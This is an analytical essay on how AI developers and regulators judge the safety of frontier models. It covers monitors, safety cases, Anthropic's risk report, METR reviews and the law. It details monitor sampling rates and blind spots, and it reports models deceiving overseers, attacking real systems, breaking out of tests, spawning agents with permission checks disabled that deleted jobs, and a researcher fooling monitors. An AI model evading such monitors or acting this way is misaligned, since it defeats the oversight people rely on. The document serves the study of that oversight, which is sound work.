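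Activation monitors are the most direct way to monitor a model that writes out less of its reasoning. A model that solves a problem silently still computes the solution in its activations, and a monitor could detect it there if researchers learn to read them. OpenAI is looking into such monitors, and Anthropic already runs some. The monitors would have to improve quickly, because another jump as large as the one from Sol to Astra would let a model silently solve maths problems that take a person more than four hours.

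Another approach, honesty training, rewards models for reporting what they did, including what they did wrong. OpenAI lists these "confessions" among the methods that might supplement the chain of thought. Many of the experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight as models come to need written reasoning less. But it has the same weakness as tests, because researchers can reward a confession only when they already know what the model did, and confessions would be most useful in the cases they can't check. A model could learn to be honest only about what people can check, and its training record would look the same as that of a model that is honest about everything.

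## What do developers and governments accept in place of verification?

Developers and governments accept a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is low, backed by tests, monitoring and expert judgement. The most detailed arguments also include some evidence from inside the model, but neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires such evidence.

### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with one claim about a system in a particular use and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

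For the office agent, the top claim might be that it sends a personnel record outside the company no more than once in ten years on average. With invented figures, the argument could run as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent opens a personnel record about 20,000 times a year | Logs, and access controls that block other attempts |
| After opening one, it tries to disclose it about once in 10,000 times | Tests |
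| The monitor blocks 95% of those attempts | Simulated leaks |

Multiplying these gives 20,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.05 = 0.1 leaks a year, or one every ten years. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the simulated leaks resemble the ones the agent would attempt, and both assumptions are doubtful. A safety case makes such assumptions explicit, so a critic can challenge them one at a time.

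Writing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years, and had missed the danger.

Anthropic has committed to producing an "affirmative case" for AI models that pass a certain level of ability. In it, the company must identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a published safety case for a frontier model.

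### Anthropic's August report, claim by claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models up to July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model called Model 2. Its longest argument is about misalignment and covers eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code to help a future model, or copying its own weights to outside computers.

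Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment: known problems, unknown problems that affect a wide range of situations, and unknown problems limited to particular situations. For each kind,

expected harm = *P* × *H* × *U*,

where *P* is the probability that it occurs, *H* is the harm it would do if nobody intervened, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Eight claims then argue that the total is small.

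| Claim | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably can't do much covertly | They are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising actions | Tests |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little harm | Known cases look like excessive zeal for a task | Tests, monitoring, judgement |
| 3. Unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, and pre-release assessments | Tests, judgement |
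| 4. Unknown misalignment in particular situations will do little harm | The same, plus how much a model would have to get right | Tests, judgement |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | Monitors should catch at least one of several attempts | Monitoring |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it for the kind in claim 3 | Little direct evidence | Judgement |
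| 7. The eight pathways cover the main dangers | Anthropic's own search for others | Judgement |
| 8. The risk from deliberate tampering is low | Hiding a backdoor is hard, and few people have a motive | Judgement |

Nearly all the evidence concerns behaviour, though some evidence from inside the models supplements it. For example, thezvi takes some reassurance from natural language autoencoders, which offer a rough check on whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Yet the conclusion is about what happens inside the model, because a computation is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. Anthropic adds that such understanding might take "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

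Claim 1 matters most, and Anthropic concedes that many of the others would fail with it. A model that could fool the pre-release assessment would probably fool the monitors too, but the formula doesn't show this dependence. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance of unknown, widespread misalignment and safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm. Then *P* × *U* is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that claim 1 is wrong, and that in this case the model has a 20% chance of being misaligned and safeguards prevent nothing. That possibility adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 1 = 1%, ten times the original estimate, so a small doubt about claim 1 can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

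### How much the monitors read

Claim 5 assumes that a misaligned model would have to try several times, and that a monitor would catch at least one attempt. This depends on how much of the company's internal traffic the monitors read. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, sets out the rates. If a monitor reads a random share *s* of the traffic, the chance that it reads at least one of *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, which gives the last column here:

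| Internal traffic | Share read | Attempts for a 95% chance that the monitor reads one |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Important tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

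Even these figures assume that the monitor recognises every harmful attempt it reads. The argument from repeated attempts is therefore quite good for the first two rows and very weak for the last two. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the changed risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Some agents were outside the monitoring system. An employee whose AI use nobody logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. People found out when they noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

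A risk report can also rely on a safeguard that is not running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for contractors who rate the models' answers, across about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the document. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its February risk report. A later search of the retained transcripts found no worrying misuse in those months, but that does not show how the company would detect another such gap.

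In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of Mythos 5's attacks during the UK tests. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts, and it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating anyway was sensible, but the final rating therefore depended on a judgement about how far to trust those arguments. thezvi agrees with the higher rating but doubts several of the claims, especially that ruling out eight listed pathways comes close to ruling out the rest.

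### What METR made of such reports

METR's verdicts on Anthropic's reports have varied. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the company had generally represented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, though more analysis would help in places. It was more critical of a section of the February risk report, which argued that the model posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. The reviewers, who had also seen non-public material, wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

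The dispute in August was over whether the pace of AI progress had doubled, a threshold that Anthropic's safety policy treats as an early warning. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a less certain answer, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. One of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

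A reader of the public report could not have found this problem, which is a strong argument for outside review. But readers then have to take much of that review on trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing.

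The terms of access vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it did not use the veto or redact anything. METR has also said that the practices in an earlier review would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

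### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

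This was a good use of behavioural evidence, because a failed test can justify holding a model back even though a pass could not show that the model is secure. OpenAI did not need to know why the model deceived people in order to decide against releasing it.

OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November is harder to interpret. When a developer revises a model until it passes, the pass is weaker evidence. If a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests, and a developer tries seven versions that all keep the flaw, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. There is no evidence that OpenAI did anything like this, and Gray Swan's private scenarios, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, provide some independent support. A developer could make a pass more informative by withholding some tests until the final version and publishing how many versions failed.

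Behavioural tests have delayed other releases too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentions that OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier Astra model because the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release, then later released the same weights to the public with more filters, under the name Claude Fable 5, so that decision was about the whole system rather than a change in the model.

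### What the law requires

| Rule | What developers must do | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect them from attack | Not required, though officials can ask for access |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Also explain in writing why the remaining risks are acceptable | Optional |
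| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents | Not required |

None of these rules requires verification. The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the European Commission's power to enforce them, which began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so officials may look inside a model. However, the Act sets no standard for what they would have to find there.

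The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to requiring a safety case. A signatory must tell the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The code mentions techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees, but only as an example of a possible safeguard.

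SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Loss of control is a separate ground for reporting only if somebody is hurt or killed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a similar breach would probably be reportable only under the deception clause. Developers can report only the deception they notice, so this duty depends on monitoring.

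The EU rules may have a similar gap. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked real systems.

At least one lawmaker has asked Anthropic for evidence beyond transcripts. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office refers to an earlier question about such evidence and points to the malicious package that Mythos 5 published after convincing itself that it was in a simulation. The office complains that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

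### Proposals for a better standard

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against making permission to use an AI system depend on explaining its internals. It proposes licensing each use separately, because AI can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In one experiment it cites, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on one complex problem the consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer.

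They would require each use of an AI system to have six things: a defined scope, outputs that someone independent can check, monitoring, a responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and a plan for withdrawing permission. Each scores 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. If the office agent had everything except a way for employees to appeal, it would score 0 and the company could not use it. They call this "calibrated verification", using "verification" in a much looser sense than proof.

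Konrad and colleagues base their proposal on how society licenses surgeons, which relies on exams, supervision, liability and the threat of losing the licence rather than a theory of the surgeon's brain. However, only internal evidence may reveal a deceptive aim. They accept that such evidence may be the most direct signal, but reply that understanding a model does not amount to controlling it. They cite a medical experiment with a 53-point gap between how well a model's internals identified a hazard and how often its answers reflected it. This reply is weak for security, because a company that can detect a dangerous plan in a model's activations can switch the agent off without correcting its answer. The proposal works best where somebody can check the output, and it would not permit unsupervised use elsewhere.

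Other writers focus on keeping models readable. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that making models more capable must not reduce scrutiny of them. They cite the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, as well as a case in which Google's Gemini broke out of an external test and hacked several companies. The main difficulty with a legal duty to keep models readable is that a developer that complied could lose customers to one that didn't. A rule that binds every developer in a market solves this problem within that market, but not abroad. The rule would also need a measure of readability that companies could not satisfy by training models to write reassuring text. OpenAI's monitorability tests could be a starting point.

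In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, require risk assessments and let the government block dangerous training. Some evidence suggests that working from inside helps. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had read them, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion will become less reliable if models need to write down less of their reasoning.

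Evaluators who work inside a company by its permission may not be independent of it, as the redactions and the veto right show. A law could address this by specifying what evaluators may see and publish, so they would not have to negotiate access. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has a different objection. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. His objection is a reason to examine who would bear the costs, but it does not show that inspections would miss problems.

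The strictest position is that nobody should build a system they can't show to be safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw such systems and others with listed "precursor" traits.

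Requiring proof of security would rule out every large model in use today, including the many that do low-risk work well. Supporters can reply that the requirement should apply only where a failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, and not to a model that sorts invoices. This is a good answer in principle, but somebody would have to decide which systems are that dangerous before anyone built them, using forecasts and tests of weaker models.

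### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

People who accept incomplete understanding of AI often point to medicine. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and nobody fully understands how they cause unconsciousness. Regulators approve medicines based on controlled trials and then watch for side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect up to one in 1,000 patients by the rule of three, so rare reactions often appear only after approval. This monitoring is far from complete. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which only 62 (9%) had documents that included a planned study of the device's performance after release.

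An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and attackers can search for the rare input that makes it fail. Drug trials have neither problem. The tablets sold next year will also contain the same molecule as the ones in the trial, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Drug companies have to give the regulator full reports of their trials, while AI developers mostly choose what outsiders may see and publish.

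Aviation is an even worse precedent for approving a system without understanding it. Testing alone cannot show that flight software is reliable enough, so regulators also control how developers write it. The accepted standard, DO-178C, requires developers of the most critical software to trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercised every part of it. No one can do this for a language model, because its weights do not correspond to written requirements. Air accident investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and the records, whereas METR investigated the Hugging Face breach by agreement with OpenAI and could not run the model responsible for most of it.
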